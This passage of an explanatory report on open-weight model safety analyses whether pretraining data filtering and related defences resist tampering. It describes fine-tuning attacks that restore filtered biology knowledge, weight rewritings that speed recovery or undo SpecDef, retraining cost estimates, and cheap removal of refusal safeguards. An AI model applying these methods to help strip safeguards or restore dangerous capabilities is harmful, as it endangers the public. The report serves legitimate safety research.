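O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered models by training them on text about sensitive biology for up to 10,000 steps, or 305 million tokens. For comparison, they attacked unfiltered models protected by representation rerouting (which they call circuit breaking), the best performer in an earlier comparison of defences. They left out TAR because it took a lot of computation, was delicate and had done poorly in outside tests. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much training as the models with defences added later.

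The difference between the two approaches was even clearer after harmless training. When fine-tuned on Wikipedia text, the rerouted models quickly regained their scores on sensitive biology, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Rerouting had hidden knowledge that was still in the weights, whereas the filtered models had learned little of it in the first place. A company that fine-tunes a filtered model on harmless data for its own purposes therefore won't bring the missing material back by accident.

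Attacks that manipulated the filtered models' internal activity while they ran did better. They raised the models' multiple-choice scores considerably, but did not work when the models had to assess each answer separately. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that these attacks improved the models' test-taking rather than their knowledge of biology.

Besides filtering the data, the researchers tried teaching the model false biology. They had a language model rewrite the sensitive papers with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of training. This seemed to slow later attacks slightly, but they found no convincing improvement over filtering alone. The false papers often raised the model's score on the sensitive questions, perhaps by making it more familiar with the subject's vocabulary.

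Stephen Casper, who co-led the study, said in a University of Oxford press release (2025) that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". The experiment can't support a claim that strong. The paper says that 10,000 steps of further training is not very much in absolute terms. Someone able to run a hundred steps could almost certainly run thousands.

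The models were also weak. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly, so there was little ability for the filter to prevent or for the attacker to restore. None of the models had been further trained to act as an assistant. The experiment is good evidence that filtering outlasts the defences developers add later, but it can't show how long filtering would protect a much more capable model.

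### Ignorant models that can look things up

A model can use a fact it never learned if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, asking the models each question with and without the abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Filtering had left intact their ability to read, which a general-purpose model needs.

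Adding representation rerouting to a filtered model made it much worse at using the abstracts. The two defences complement each other because filtering limits what the model has learned, and rerouting interferes with how it processes dangerous text someone gives it. But rerouting is easy to undo. When O'Brien and colleagues combined fine-tuning with the abstracts, every model they tested answered the questions well. Casper and colleagues describe tamper-resistant protection against this kind of attack as an unsolved problem.

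This matters most for models that search the web by themselves. The developer of a hosted model can restrict its search tool or monitor what it retrieves. Anyone running an open model can connect it to any search tool or collection of documents without the developer knowing. Filtering therefore offers little protection when the dangerous information is easy to find and a single document contains the whole answer, although the model adds little in those cases.

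Filtering might still help on harder tasks. The test gave each model the right abstract, whereas someone working on a real problem has to decide what to look for, recognise reliable sources and combine what they say. A model that never learned the subject might do badly at all of this. Casper and colleagues want researchers to compare models trained with and without the dangerous data on complex tasks with search tools, which would show how much filtering helps when a model can look things up. Until someone does, the resistance that O'Brien and colleagues measured applies to what a model can do from memory.

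### How much a filter has to remove

Other attempts at filtering have had weaker results. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic used a classifier to remove harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model's margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by a third, and its useful abilities survived. OpenAI also filtered the training data for gpt-oss, but Casper and colleagues cite a study by Wallace and colleagues as finding that the filtering was ineffective. Casper's group thinks the details of a filter may matter a great deal, but developers seldom publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used to do it, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong.

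Some failures may come from fragments that slip through the filter. OpenAI's early model GPT-2 learned some basic French from French phrases in a few of its English training documents, as Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A filter that accepts or rejects whole documents must either let such fragments in or discard a lot of useful text with them.

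Rathi and Radford therefore filtered individual tokens. In one version they left the unwanted tokens in the text but did not train the model to predict them, and in another they replaced each one with a blank marker. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge and tried to preserve knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. For the same loss of medical ability, filtering tokens reduced the models' ability in biology less than filtering documents did.

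Removing all the data about a topic may still not be enough if the model can learn the topic from similar data. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) examined this by applying a set of tests called BioRiskEval to Evo 2, an open model that processes genetic sequences much as a language model processes text. Evo 2's developers had left a large class of viruses out of its training data.

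Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the seven-billion-weight version of Evo 2 on some of the viruses missing from its training data, then tested it on a close relative they had held back. Within 50 steps, the model predicted the relative's sequences as well as it predicted harmless sequences from its original training data. This took 43 minutes on one data-centre chip. In this case, an attacker would need data only on the virus's relatives, not on the virus itself.

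Training on more distant relatives helped much less. When Wei and colleagues held back a wider group of viruses, 1,000 steps of training on neighbouring groups reduced a measure of the model's prediction error by about 20% in one case, leaving it still higher than on harmless sequences. In another case, 2,000 steps made no significant difference. The 50-step result therefore shows that a model can easily fill a narrow gap when it has closely related data, but not that 50 steps would undo every filter.

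Performance on a second virus-related task was also slower to recover. Fine-tuning for 2,000 steps, or about 29 chip-hours, raised the correlation between Evo 2's predictions and laboratory measurements from 0.03 to 0.16. That was close to the score of a protein model whose developers had not filtered out viruses. But Wei and colleagues got nearly the same score without fine-tuning Evo 2, by fitting a simple statistical tool to its internal activity. They conclude that Evo 2 had picked up relevant knowledge from the data that remained after filtering.

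Part of that score probably came from the several thousand laboratory measurements used to train the statistical tool, rather than from Evo 2. When Wei and colleagues fitted the same kind of tool to Llama, a language model with no training on genetic sequences, it reached about two-thirds of Evo 2's score. They had no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 to compare with, so they could not measure how much the filter had removed. They describe the correlations as modest and say that nobody could readily exploit Evo 2's current abilities for harm.

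Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues made the missing comparison in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026) by training matching models with and without the excluded data. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute. They built a protein language model in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, and tried both narrow and broad filters. The broadest removed every viral protein and anything closely resembling one.

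The widest filter removed 4.8% of the training entries and the narrowest removed 0.11%. In the model with 650 million weights, removing 42 times as much data made the increase in error on viral proteins only 1.6 times as large. Even the widest filter left performance on other proteins almost unchanged. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some groups of viruses, the error rose mostly on proteins from those groups, which fits Wei and colleagues' finding that knowledge transfers poorly between distant relatives.

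Differences in how much was filtered out, and in how closely related the material still available was, thus explain much of the disagreement. If a filter removes only one narrow topic, the model needs little help to fill the gap because closely related material remains in the data, but if it removes the whole surrounding subject area, the attacker has to supply all of it. *Deep Ignorance* removed a fairly wide area of biology, whereas the fastest recovery of Evo 2 involved a single virus, and the attacker already had data on its close relatives. By this reasoning, computer security remains a poor candidate for filtering, because defenders need the model to know the material most closely related to attacks.

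### What happens in larger models

Filtering could become easier or harder to undo as models grow. Larger models learn more from each example, so they might need less data to recover the missing knowledge, or learn more from the fragments that a filter misses. But unfiltered models also become much better at the dangerous subject as they grow, while filtered ones may not, so an attacker would have more knowledge to restore.

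Rathi and Radford measured the gap for models from 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. Their measure is how much computing the filter wastes for anyone who wanted the missing ability:

$$S = \frac{C}{C'}, \qquad \text{where } L_{\text{unfiltered}}(C') = L_{\text{filtered}}(C)$$

Filtering medical documents out of the training data left the largest models no better at predicting medical text than unfiltered models trained with about a thirtieth of the computing. With token filtering, the figure was less than a seven-thousandth. The token-filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. Token filtering was also ten times more robust to adversarial fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method.

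Maiwald and colleagues saw the same trend in protein models. From the smallest model size to the largest, filtered models improved only 36% as much as unfiltered ones on one virus-related task, but 99% as much on the same task with non-viral proteins.

The filtered models were nevertheless cheap to retrain. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned them on the excluded proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. They measured the computing in exaFLOPs, each of which is a billion billion arithmetic operations, and assumed a price of $4 for an hour on one data-centre chip. At that price, undoing the widest filter cost roughly the following:

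| Model size (weights) | Computing to restore prediction of viral proteins | Cost | Cost for a second virus-related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million and 35 million | Under 0.04 exaFLOPs | Under $0.15 | Under $0.50 |
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | Under $0.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | $2–4 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | $16–23 |

The ranges are wide because the researchers checked the models only at intervals. The attack also did little damage to performance on non-viral proteins. In the model with 650 million weights, the error on those proteins rose less than a tenth as much as the error on viral proteins fell, so an attacker would still have a useful model.

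Larger models improved faster per step, as Maiwald and colleagues expected, but they had so much more to regain that recovery took more tokens overall. The largest model had about 4.6 times as many weights as the second largest and cost three to six times as much to restore. If cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion weights would cost about $5,000 to $8,000. That projection is little more than a guess, because it extrapolates a hundredfold from small protein models, but it suggests that size alone might not stop a funded group from restoring a model.

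It is also unclear whether resistance grows faster than the cost of training the model. Maiwald and colleagues found that larger models needed a greater share of their original training tokens to recover, and note that Rathi and Radford found the opposite. The teams' training methods may explain part of the difference. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount of text, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more, so the same amount of retraining is a smaller share of a larger model's total.

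An $80 attack on a protein model does not necessarily contradict the resistance that *Deep Ignorance* reported, because the attacks differed in length. The two largest protein models needed roughly a billion tokens to recover fully on the main task. *Deep Ignorance* stopped at 305 million, which would have left these protein models short of full recovery too. Proteins and scientific prose are too different for a direct comparison, but the results are compatible with a safeguard that is much harder to remove than refusal training and still cheap to remove.

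Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once and for less time than the original developers of this design did. The filter's effect was still growing when they stopped, so longer training might have made it larger. They also tested only one form of fine-tuning, and an attack that needs fewer resources may exist.

### Who has the missing data

In all these attacks, the attacker already had suitable data. That is realistic for protein models because most of the relevant sequences are in public databases, which is why Maiwald and colleagues left the cost of finding them out of their figures. For a language model, the attacker needs text that explains a specialised subject accurately and in enough detail, and someone who can recognise it.

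For their attacks, O'Brien and colleagues used a ready-made collection of 24,453 papers that WMDP's creators had assembled with expert help. O'Brien's team had also used these papers to build the filter, so the attack data matched the missing material unusually well. WMDP's creators reported spending more than $200,000 on its datasets and questions. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good attack data could cost tens of thousands of dollars, and that truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble than these fairly harmless papers. If so, C<sub>data</sub> would be far larger than the computing bill, and a real attack would cost more than the published ones suggest.

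An attacker may need much less text than the researchers used, or text of lower quality. Nobody has established how much an attack's success depends on the effort spent on its dataset. Once someone has assembled a good dataset, others can easily copy it and use it on every later model. The documents a developer filtered out would make an excellent dataset if they leaked, so O'Brien and colleagues kept theirs private. Someone who has the documents may not need to retrain the model, since they can include the relevant ones in the prompt.

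Training on harmless, partly related data can also restore part of the ability that filtering removed. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter had never excluded. Its score on the equivalent viral task rose from 0.14 to 0.21, closing 63% of the original gap. An unfiltered model given the same extra training also improved and stayed clearly ahead.

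This gives developers a reason to filter most carefully the data that is hard to obtain elsewhere. Maiwald and colleagues suggest controlling access to the data needed to train models on dangerous tasks, and are encouraged by how much their models depended on data from each group of viruses. Such controls would work best for new data, because nobody can withdraw what is already public.

### Knowledge and attitudes

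Filtering has mostly failed to protect a model's attitudes, such as whether it refuses requests or produces abuse. O'Brien and colleagues discuss Maini et al. (2025) and another team, who filtered toxic and other harmful text from pretraining and then trained the models to behave safely. Some of the filtered models were easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. When O'Brien and colleagues ran fine-tuning attacks on the models from Maini et al., filtering gave no consistent advantage.

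They suggest that the difference depends on how much information the behaviour requires. A model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory procedure, and those facts come from a small share of its training documents. It needs almost no precise facts to be rude or to attempt a harmful request. It can build such behaviour from ordinary language, so no filter can remove everything that makes it possible, and a few examples are enough to bring it back. Some exposure to harmful text may even help a model learn what to avoid. This remains a hypothesis, although it fits both sets of results.

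In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tested filtering at a later stage of training, fine-tuning. They looked for the examples that taught a model habits such as using bold type or presenting both sides of a question, removed the 10% or 25% most responsible, and retrained the model. For most habits, this worked no better than removing examples at random. The model still told users that their feelings were valid, although only about 0.2% of the examples contained similar wording. Training only on programming problems also produced many of the same habits, which suggests that the model had acquired them before fine-tuning and that fine-tuning merely brought them out.

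Refusal was the exception, because removing the examples that taught it made the model refuse less, and putting them back restored the behavior. This was a small experiment on fine-tuning data, so it provides little evidence about pretraining filters. But if a model's refusals depend on a limited set of examples from late in training, that would help explain why a little further training can undo them.

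A related worry is that filtering makes refusal harder to teach, because a model can't decline a dangerous request it doesn't recognise. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions, and the models with token filtering learned to refuse them better than the unfiltered one. But medicine is a broad and easily recognised subject, and a model might still miss a dangerous request that looks like routine science.

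Filtering therefore suits harms that depend on specialised facts, especially when they come from a field most users don't need. It does little against harassment, propaganda or simple fraud, which require only ordinary language skills. A developer who filters out dangerous biology still needs to train the model to refuse other harmful requests, and an attacker can remove those refusals as easily as from any other open model. The altered model would then try to answer questions about the missing biology, but it would often get them wrong unless someone retrained it on the subject or gave it the right documents.

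## Whether resistance can be proved

O'Brien and colleagues attacked the filtered *Deep Ignorance* models for up to 10,000 steps, but their results cover only the attacks they tried. Someone may find a faster attack, as Qi and colleagues did for TAR. A mathematical proof could cover every attack of a stated kind, including untried ones. No proof could show that an attack must cost more than training a comparable model from scratch, but a proven minimum well below that might still stop most attackers.

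### Certificates

In October 2026 Rosati and colleagues set out what such a proof, or certificate, would have to contain. It starts from a known property of the released weights θ, written γ(θ), and a rule B that converts this property into a minimum number of training steps. A certificate against a single attack A requires:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

Here τ is the recovery time, counted in training steps. A certificate against a family of attacks 𝔄 has to hold for the fastest attack in the family:

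$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \min_{A \in \mathfrak{A}} \tau^{\epsilon}(\theta; A)$$

A certificate that covers only a slow attack can be correct but offer no protection, because an attacker could use a faster one. The definition also counts only training steps, so a certificate expressed in money would have to add the cost of anything the attacker does to the model before training.

The rule B must hold for every model it covers. It gives two models with the same value of γ the same minimum, so if an attacker can retrain one of them quickly, the minimum for both must be low.

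### One function, many sets of weights

Two models with different weights can give identical answers to every question, so testing their outputs can't tell them apart. For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its output is a × b. The attacker wants an output of 1, so the loss is ½(ab − 1)². The weights a = b ≈ 0.316 give an output of 0.1, and so do a = 1 and b = 0.1.

They learn at different speeds, however. Gradient descent, the basic training method, changes each weight in proportion to how strongly that weight affects the loss. With a step size of η, one step raises the output by approximately:

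$$\Delta(ab) \approx \eta\,(1 - ab)\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

The sum a² + b² is 0.2 for the balanced weights and 1.01 for the uneven ones, so the uneven model at first learns about five times faster. With a step size of 0.1, four ways of writing the same model behave as follows:

| Starting weights | a² + b² | Output after one step | Steps to reach an output of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.316 and 0.316 | 0.2 | 0.12 | 22 |
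| 1 and 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.19 | 14 |
| 3 and 0.033 | 9 | 0.91 | 1 |
| 10 and 0.01 | 100 | 9.1 | Never, because each step overshoots by more |

A developer who released the balanced version and tested it with this attack would report a resistance of 22 steps. But an attacker could first rewrite the weights as 3 and 0.033, which doesn't change the model's outputs, and then finish the attack in one step.

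Real language models also have rewritings that leave every output unchanged. If a certificate depends on a property that these rewritings don't affect, it has to hold for all of them, including the fastest:

$$B(\gamma(\theta)) \le \min_{g \in G} \tau^{\epsilon}(g(\theta); A)$$

G is the set of rewritings, and g(θ) is the model after one of them. Despite this ceiling, the certificate could still be high if every rewriting of the model were slow to retrain.

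Rosati and colleagues used unlearning to suppress the ability of BERT-Tiny, a language model, to recognise two categories of news. They then rewrote the model without changing its outputs, which cut the time needed to recover this ability from 280 steps to 25. This was a single comparison on a very small model.

### No information and fast recovery

Supporters of filtering and unlearning hope that a model will be slow to relearn dangerous material if no information about it remains. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

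For filtering, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the harmful dataset and the model's weights. This is zero if the developer removes the whole dataset and the remaining data was collected independently of it. For unlearning, the relevant quantity is the mutual information between the correct answers to harmful questions and the model's internal representation of those questions. If this is zero, nobody can predict the answers from the representation any better than they could from how common each answer is.

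Rewriting the weights without changing what the model does leaves both quantities the same, so the ceiling applies to any certificate based on those quantities. Rosati and colleagues also found an example in which both are zero and the ceiling is a single step.

In their example, the input X is equally likely to be −1 or +1, and the correct answer is simply X. The model outputs aX, and its developer releases it with a = 0. It therefore outputs 0 every time, which reveals nothing about the answer. An attacker's loss is:

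$$L(a) = \tfrac{1}{2}(a-1)^2$$

At a = 0 the slope of this loss is −1, so one step of size 1 moves a to 1, and the model answers perfectly. A developer who had never trained on the harmful data would also have left a at 0. A certificate based only on zero information has to cover this model, so it can't guarantee that an attack will need more than one step.

The model recovered so quickly because its input already contained what the task required, and it only had to connect the input to the output. A language model with good general knowledge of biology may be in a somewhat similar position for some dangerous topics, but not for those that depend on facts it has never seen.

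Zero information doesn't imply fast recovery either. If the output is abX, the weights (a, b) = (0, 1) and (0, 0) both make the model output 0 every time. From (0, 1), one step is again enough. From (0, 0), gradient descent never changes anything, because each weight's gradient is multiplied by the other weight, which is zero. An attacker could easily get around this by moving the weights slightly before training, but the example shows that models with the same information can have very different recovery times under the same attack.

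The order of training can also change the recovery time without changing the information the model retains. Suppose a model with one weight trains on a single harmful example, which moves the weight to +0.1 or −0.1 depending on the answer. It then trains on 20 safe examples, each of which shrinks the weight by a tenth, leaving it at about ±0.012. The harmful answer can still be read from the weight's sign, but it hardly affects the model's behaviour, and an attacker starts slightly further from the goal than if the harmful example had come last. When Rosati and colleagues varied the training order in a language model with 160 million weights, recovery generally took fewer steps if the target material had come later.

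### Retesting the Deep Ignorance models

Rosati and colleagues then tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the stricter filter. They altered the filtered model's weights so that it would train faster, and the unfiltered model's so that it would train more slowly. Each change took a single pass through some of the weights, needed no extra data or training, and left the model's answers the same.

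The attack consisted of 293 updates of plain gradient descent on WMDP's biology questions, with 100 questions held back for testing. Rosati and colleagues ran it three times on each version, changing the order of the training questions, and got the following averages:

| | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-back questions | Median updates to first reach 60% on training questions |
|---|---|---|---|
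| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to train faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to train more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewriting eliminated the filtered model's disadvantage on the training questions. On the held-back questions, the gap narrowed from about 15 points to six. The held-back questions test knowledge better, because a model can do well on training questions partly by memorising the answers. But six points is only six questions, and all the runs used the same hundred, so repeating the attack did little to show whether another set would give the same gap.

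The slowed version of the unfiltered model scored below the filtered model on the held-back questions, even though its developers had removed nothing from its training data. Slow recovery therefore doesn't prove that knowledge is missing. The slowed model also isn't a useful safeguard, because an attacker could rewrite it again.

In their introduction, Rosati and colleagues claim that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues reported is "simply artifacts of the parameterization", meaning the particular way of writing the weights, and that filtering may provide little or no tamper resistance once this is taken into account. Later they limit the conclusion to these runs and this training budget, and say that filtering and unlearning can still slow an attack. Their evidence supports this narrower conclusion much better.

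One reason is that they never rewrote the unfiltered model to train faster. By their own argument, a fair comparison would use the fastest version of each model. The same kind of rewriting might also speed up the unfiltered model, which could widen the gap again.

This attack also differed greatly from the original one, in which O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on scientific papers for much longer. It used a few hundred steps and questions in the test's own style, which can teach a model how the test works. The unfiltered model had already trained on the dangerous material, yet it reached 60% on the held-back questions, well above the 43% it scored before any attack in the original study. Part of the improvement in every version of the model may therefore be better test-taking.

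Another limitation, which Rosati and colleagues note, is that their exact formula for the effect applies only to plain gradient descent. Most people fine-tune language models with methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, and these respond differently to rewriting.

Rewriting also can't give a model facts it lacks. Before the attack, the rewritten filtered model had the same knowledge as the original, so the attacker still had to supply the missing material. The new test doesn't contradict the finding that filtered models failed to recover when trained on Wikipedia text, but it does show that a step count from one version of a model is a poor measure of how long the missing knowledge would take to restore.

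An earlier comparison by some of the same researchers is more favourable to filtering. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measured how many steps several defended models took to reach 60% on the biology questions. At the fastest training setting tested, representation rerouting lasted about 23 steps, TAR about 66 and the strictly filtered *Deep Ignorance* model about 126, which is still far short of 10,000. The filtered model had a different and weaker starting point from the others, which may account for some of its lead.

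### Slowing all training by design

Rewriting a model can obstruct training as well as speed it up. In the last row of the two-weight example, training a model with weights of 10 and 0.01 becomes unstable because the loss curves so sharply that an ordinary step goes far past the target. An attacker would have to take much smaller steps, and therefore more of them.

Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, in *Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, proposed using this to lock a model against training on any task. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* develops the method, called SpecDef. A weight matrix stretches its input by different amounts in different directions, and SpecDef greatly increases the largest of these amounts in selected layers. It also inserts extra layers that cancel the change, so the model's answers stay the same. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b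 took less than 15 seconds, and scores on tests of other abilities changed by at most about a point.

The theory behind SpecDef links curvature to the number of training steps. For a bowl-shaped loss and the best method that relies only on the slope, the number of steps that guarantees success is about:

$$k \approx \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2}{\epsilon}}$$

L is a limit on how sharply the loss curves, θ<sub>0</sub> is the released model, θ<sub>*</sub> is the model the attacker wants, and ε is the remaining loss the attacker will accept. Making L a million times larger multiplies this number by a thousand. If L is large enough, the safe step size becomes so small that the changes have no practical effect on the weights.

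In tests on Llama-3.1-8B, strong versions of SpecDef made the model collapse within a few dozen steps of training, before it could relearn the biology that unlearning had suppressed. Rosati and colleagues count a collapse as a success for the defender because the attacker ends up without a useful model. Three training methods that take curvature into account also failed against strong enough versions. Weak versions did not reliably stop the attack and sometimes made it faster.

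These results assume an attacker who trains the model more or less as released. Rosati and colleagues suggest SpecDef could also prevent people from removing safeguards by accident, but it would do this by blocking all fine-tuning, including legitimate uses. They have since worked on a version that limits the effect to particular kinds of data, with guarantees that hold under stated assumptions about the attack.

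### What an informed attacker can undo

*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control* also contains a proof that methods like SpecDef can't stop a sufficiently knowledgeable attacker. If the defender's largest stretching factor is M, the attacker can rewrite the model in a larger form whose largest factor is only:

$$M^{1/k}$$

Here k is roughly how many times larger the new model is. If M is a million, a model twice as large reduces it to 1,000, one three times as large to 100, and one six times as large to 10. The model size an attacker needs therefore grows much more slowly than the strength of the defence.

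Rosati and colleagues tested this on a language model with 360 million weights, after applying SpecDef to all its layers. To undo the defence, an attacker had to make the model about four times larger at one strength, six times larger at ten times that strength, and ten times larger at a hundred times that strength. Making the model ten times larger raised the memory needed from 1.6 to 9.3 gigabytes and the time per step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. That is a minor inconvenience for a model this small, but making gpt-oss-120b ten times larger would put the attack beyond most individuals. There may be ways around SpecDef itself that take less computation, because it does not hide its changes.

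The proof covers more than SpecDef. Under fairly standard assumptions about a network's inputs and components, any method that can slow training without limit while preserving the model's answers has to change the model's weight matrices, and the same attack applies. Rosati and colleagues conclude that controlling the speed of training can't secure a model against well-resourced attackers, though they think it could still be a meaningful barrier to people with little computing power.

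### Gaps between a bound and a guarantee

Some theoretical arguments for resistance prove less than they seem to. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers*, examine defences that try to make a model's loss curve much more sharply in some directions than in others. The ratio of the greatest curvature to the least is called the condition number, κ. The usual argument for these defences relies on the following result:

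$$\lVert\theta_t - \theta_*\rVert^2 \le \left(1 - \frac{1}{\kappa}\right)^t \lVert\theta_0 - \theta_*\rVert^2$$

The left side is the squared distance between the attacker's model after t steps and the model the attacker wants. If κ is 1,000, at most 37% of the original squared distance remains after 1,000 steps. The actual amount could be close to zero, because the formula limits only how slow the attack can be. It therefore doesn't provide the upper limit on the attacker's speed that a certificate needs.

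Nguyen and colleagues derive such a limit and find that it depends on the slope of the harmful loss as well as its curvature. Their defence, BECON, is therefore designed to make the harmful loss almost flat around the released model, so that each step achieves little. However, the proof assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which language models don't have. The limit also depends on the slope along the attacker's whole path, and flattening the loss near the released weights doesn't control the slope farther away.

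A flat region alone may not be much of an obstacle, because an attacker can take larger steps. In their October paper, Rosati and colleagues tested a small classifier whose released output contained no information about the answer. Shrinking one of its fixed sets of weights to a fiftieth of its original size increased the median recovery time from one step to 306. But this only made the slope smaller, so a correspondingly larger step size would have restored the original speed exactly. Nguyen and colleagues try to prevent this by combining the flat region with high curvature, which makes large steps unstable.

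Limiting how far the weights move doesn't guarantee safety either. In *Safety Anchor* (2026), researchers trained a model on harmful examples while keeping its weights very close to their original values. The harmful ability came back even though the weights moved less than half as far as in ordinary harmless training. A model has so many weights that training can usually restore harmful abilities despite such a limit.

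Other defences work only under a condition that the attacker may be able to break. *Gradient Immunity* (2026) presents a method that stops harmful examples from changing the weights during fine-tuning. The method can hold as long as it blocks every harmful example, but it fails if some get through. A proof of its resistance would therefore also have to show that it blocks every harmful example an attacker might write.

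### Narrower guarantees

Researchers can prove more when they restrict the attack or the claim. In Choi's *Secret Coordinates*, the developer rewrites a model's weights before publishing it and keeps a secret key that makes the model easier to edit. Choi proves that certain edits to particular parts of the model are harder without the key, but only for two-layer linear models. The proof would not necessarily apply to someone who retrained the whole model.

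*Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a different kind of certificate, a cryptographic proof that someone has changed a model only in a declared way, for example by altering a limited number of weights. The proof keeps the weights secret, and for GPT-2 it took about a hundredth of a second to check. A company could use it to reassure customers about a model it had adapted. The proof doesn't establish how the altered model behaves, and an attacker working alone has no reason to provide one.

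A complete guarantee would also have to cover attackers who don't modify the released model. *Undistillable Open Language Models with Teacher Scrambling* points out that even if nobody could alter a model, an attacker might train a second model to imitate it and then alter the copy. It proposes changing the probabilities that the original assigns to less likely tokens, so that a copy learns less from them. The SpecDef analysis excludes this attack.

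The proofs from 2026 show that a certificate cannot rest on information content alone, and that slower training alone cannot secure a model against informed attackers. They leave open a certificate that combines information content with limits on how quickly any permitted attack can change the model. Rosati and colleagues say such a certificate would have to limit the attacker's progress throughout the attack, because a model's response to training can change along the way. It would also have to hold for every rewriting of the model that the attacker could reach.

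Even that certificate would leave out the cost of finding suitable data, because its definition takes the attacker's dataset as given.

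## Whether a higher cost stops the people who matter

A safeguard that reliably withstood 10,000 steps of retraining would be a large advance on most built so far. But it would prevent harm only if those steps cost more than dangerous people can and will spend, and if nobody who paid for the retraining shared the resulting model.

### From steps to dollars

The longest attacks on the *Deep Ignorance* models trained 6.9 billion weights on 305 million tokens. At about six operations per weight for each token, the total is:

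$$6 \times (6.9 \times 10^{9}) \times (3.05 \times 10^{8}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{19}\ \text{operations}$$

One data-centre chip sustaining 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second would finish the computation in just under nine hours. Maiwald and colleagues assume rental prices of $4 an hour for Nvidia's H100 chip and $5 for its H200, so the computation would cost $35 to $44. Their own estimate, based on how long the original attacks took, is close to ten chip-hours and $50.

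The same calculation puts a price on weaker defences and larger models. Every row below assumes the 30,500 tokens per step of the *Deep Ignorance* attacks:

| Attack | Chip-hours | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| 500 steps on 8 billion weights, roughly what TAR's designers say it withstands | 0.5 | $2–3 |
| 10,000 steps on 6.9 billion weights | 9 | $35–44 |
| 10,000 steps on 50 billion active weights | 64 | $250–320 |
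| 100,000 steps on 50 billion active weights | 640 | $2,500–3,200 |

These figures are arithmetic, not measurements, and they leave out data, skill and failed attempts.

The lower rows count active weights because many large models use only some of their weights for each token, and the amount of computing depends on how many they use. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, lists the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 with 671 billion weights, 37 billion of them active, and Kimi K2 with a trillion, 32 billion of them active. A model with 50 billion active weights would cost more to retrain than either.

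DeepSeek's training run is a rough check on the formula. According to the same guide, the run took 2.788 million chip-hours to process 14.8 trillion tokens. At that rate, 305 million tokens would take 57 chip-hours, while the formula gives 47 for a model the size of DeepSeek's.

The number of active weights understates one difficulty, because the attacker has to load the whole model. At one byte per weight, a trillion weights fill the memory of more than a dozen 80-gigabyte chips, and training needs extra memory. Spreading the work over many chips need not cost much more, but it is harder to set up than a job on a single chip. But the attacker may not need such a large model. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* points out that a small, specialised model routinely beats a large, general one within a narrow field.

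The cost in the second row is consistent with the tens of dollars that Casper and colleagues estimated for such an attack, but an attacker would have to rent about 50 chips at once to finish in ten minutes.

### The price of removing refusals

Removing a model's refusals takes far fewer resources than restoring knowledge it lacks. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching AI access to risk, reviews the early experiments. In one, Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200 of computing. In another, Yang and colleagues undid safety training with only about a hundred examples. More recently, the Financial Times reported in an investigation published in The Irish Times that it had stripped the guardrails from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware.

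A team at RAND led by Steph Guerra tested several open-weight models in 2026 and reached a similar conclusion. In an interview RAND published, Guerra called tampering with the models to remove their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". She did not name the models or give a price, so her finding can't be compared with the others in dollars. She said that obtaining a highly capable open model and removing its refusals was "within reach of many capable actors", which is a narrower claim than saying anyone could do it.

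Her finding concerns safeguards that make a model refuse certain questions. It doesn't show how much effort it would take to restore knowledge that a developer had filtered out. The UK AI Security Institute's summary of the protein-model experiments, *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), says that the effort needed to remove safeguards varies and is not always clear.

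### What the bill leaves out

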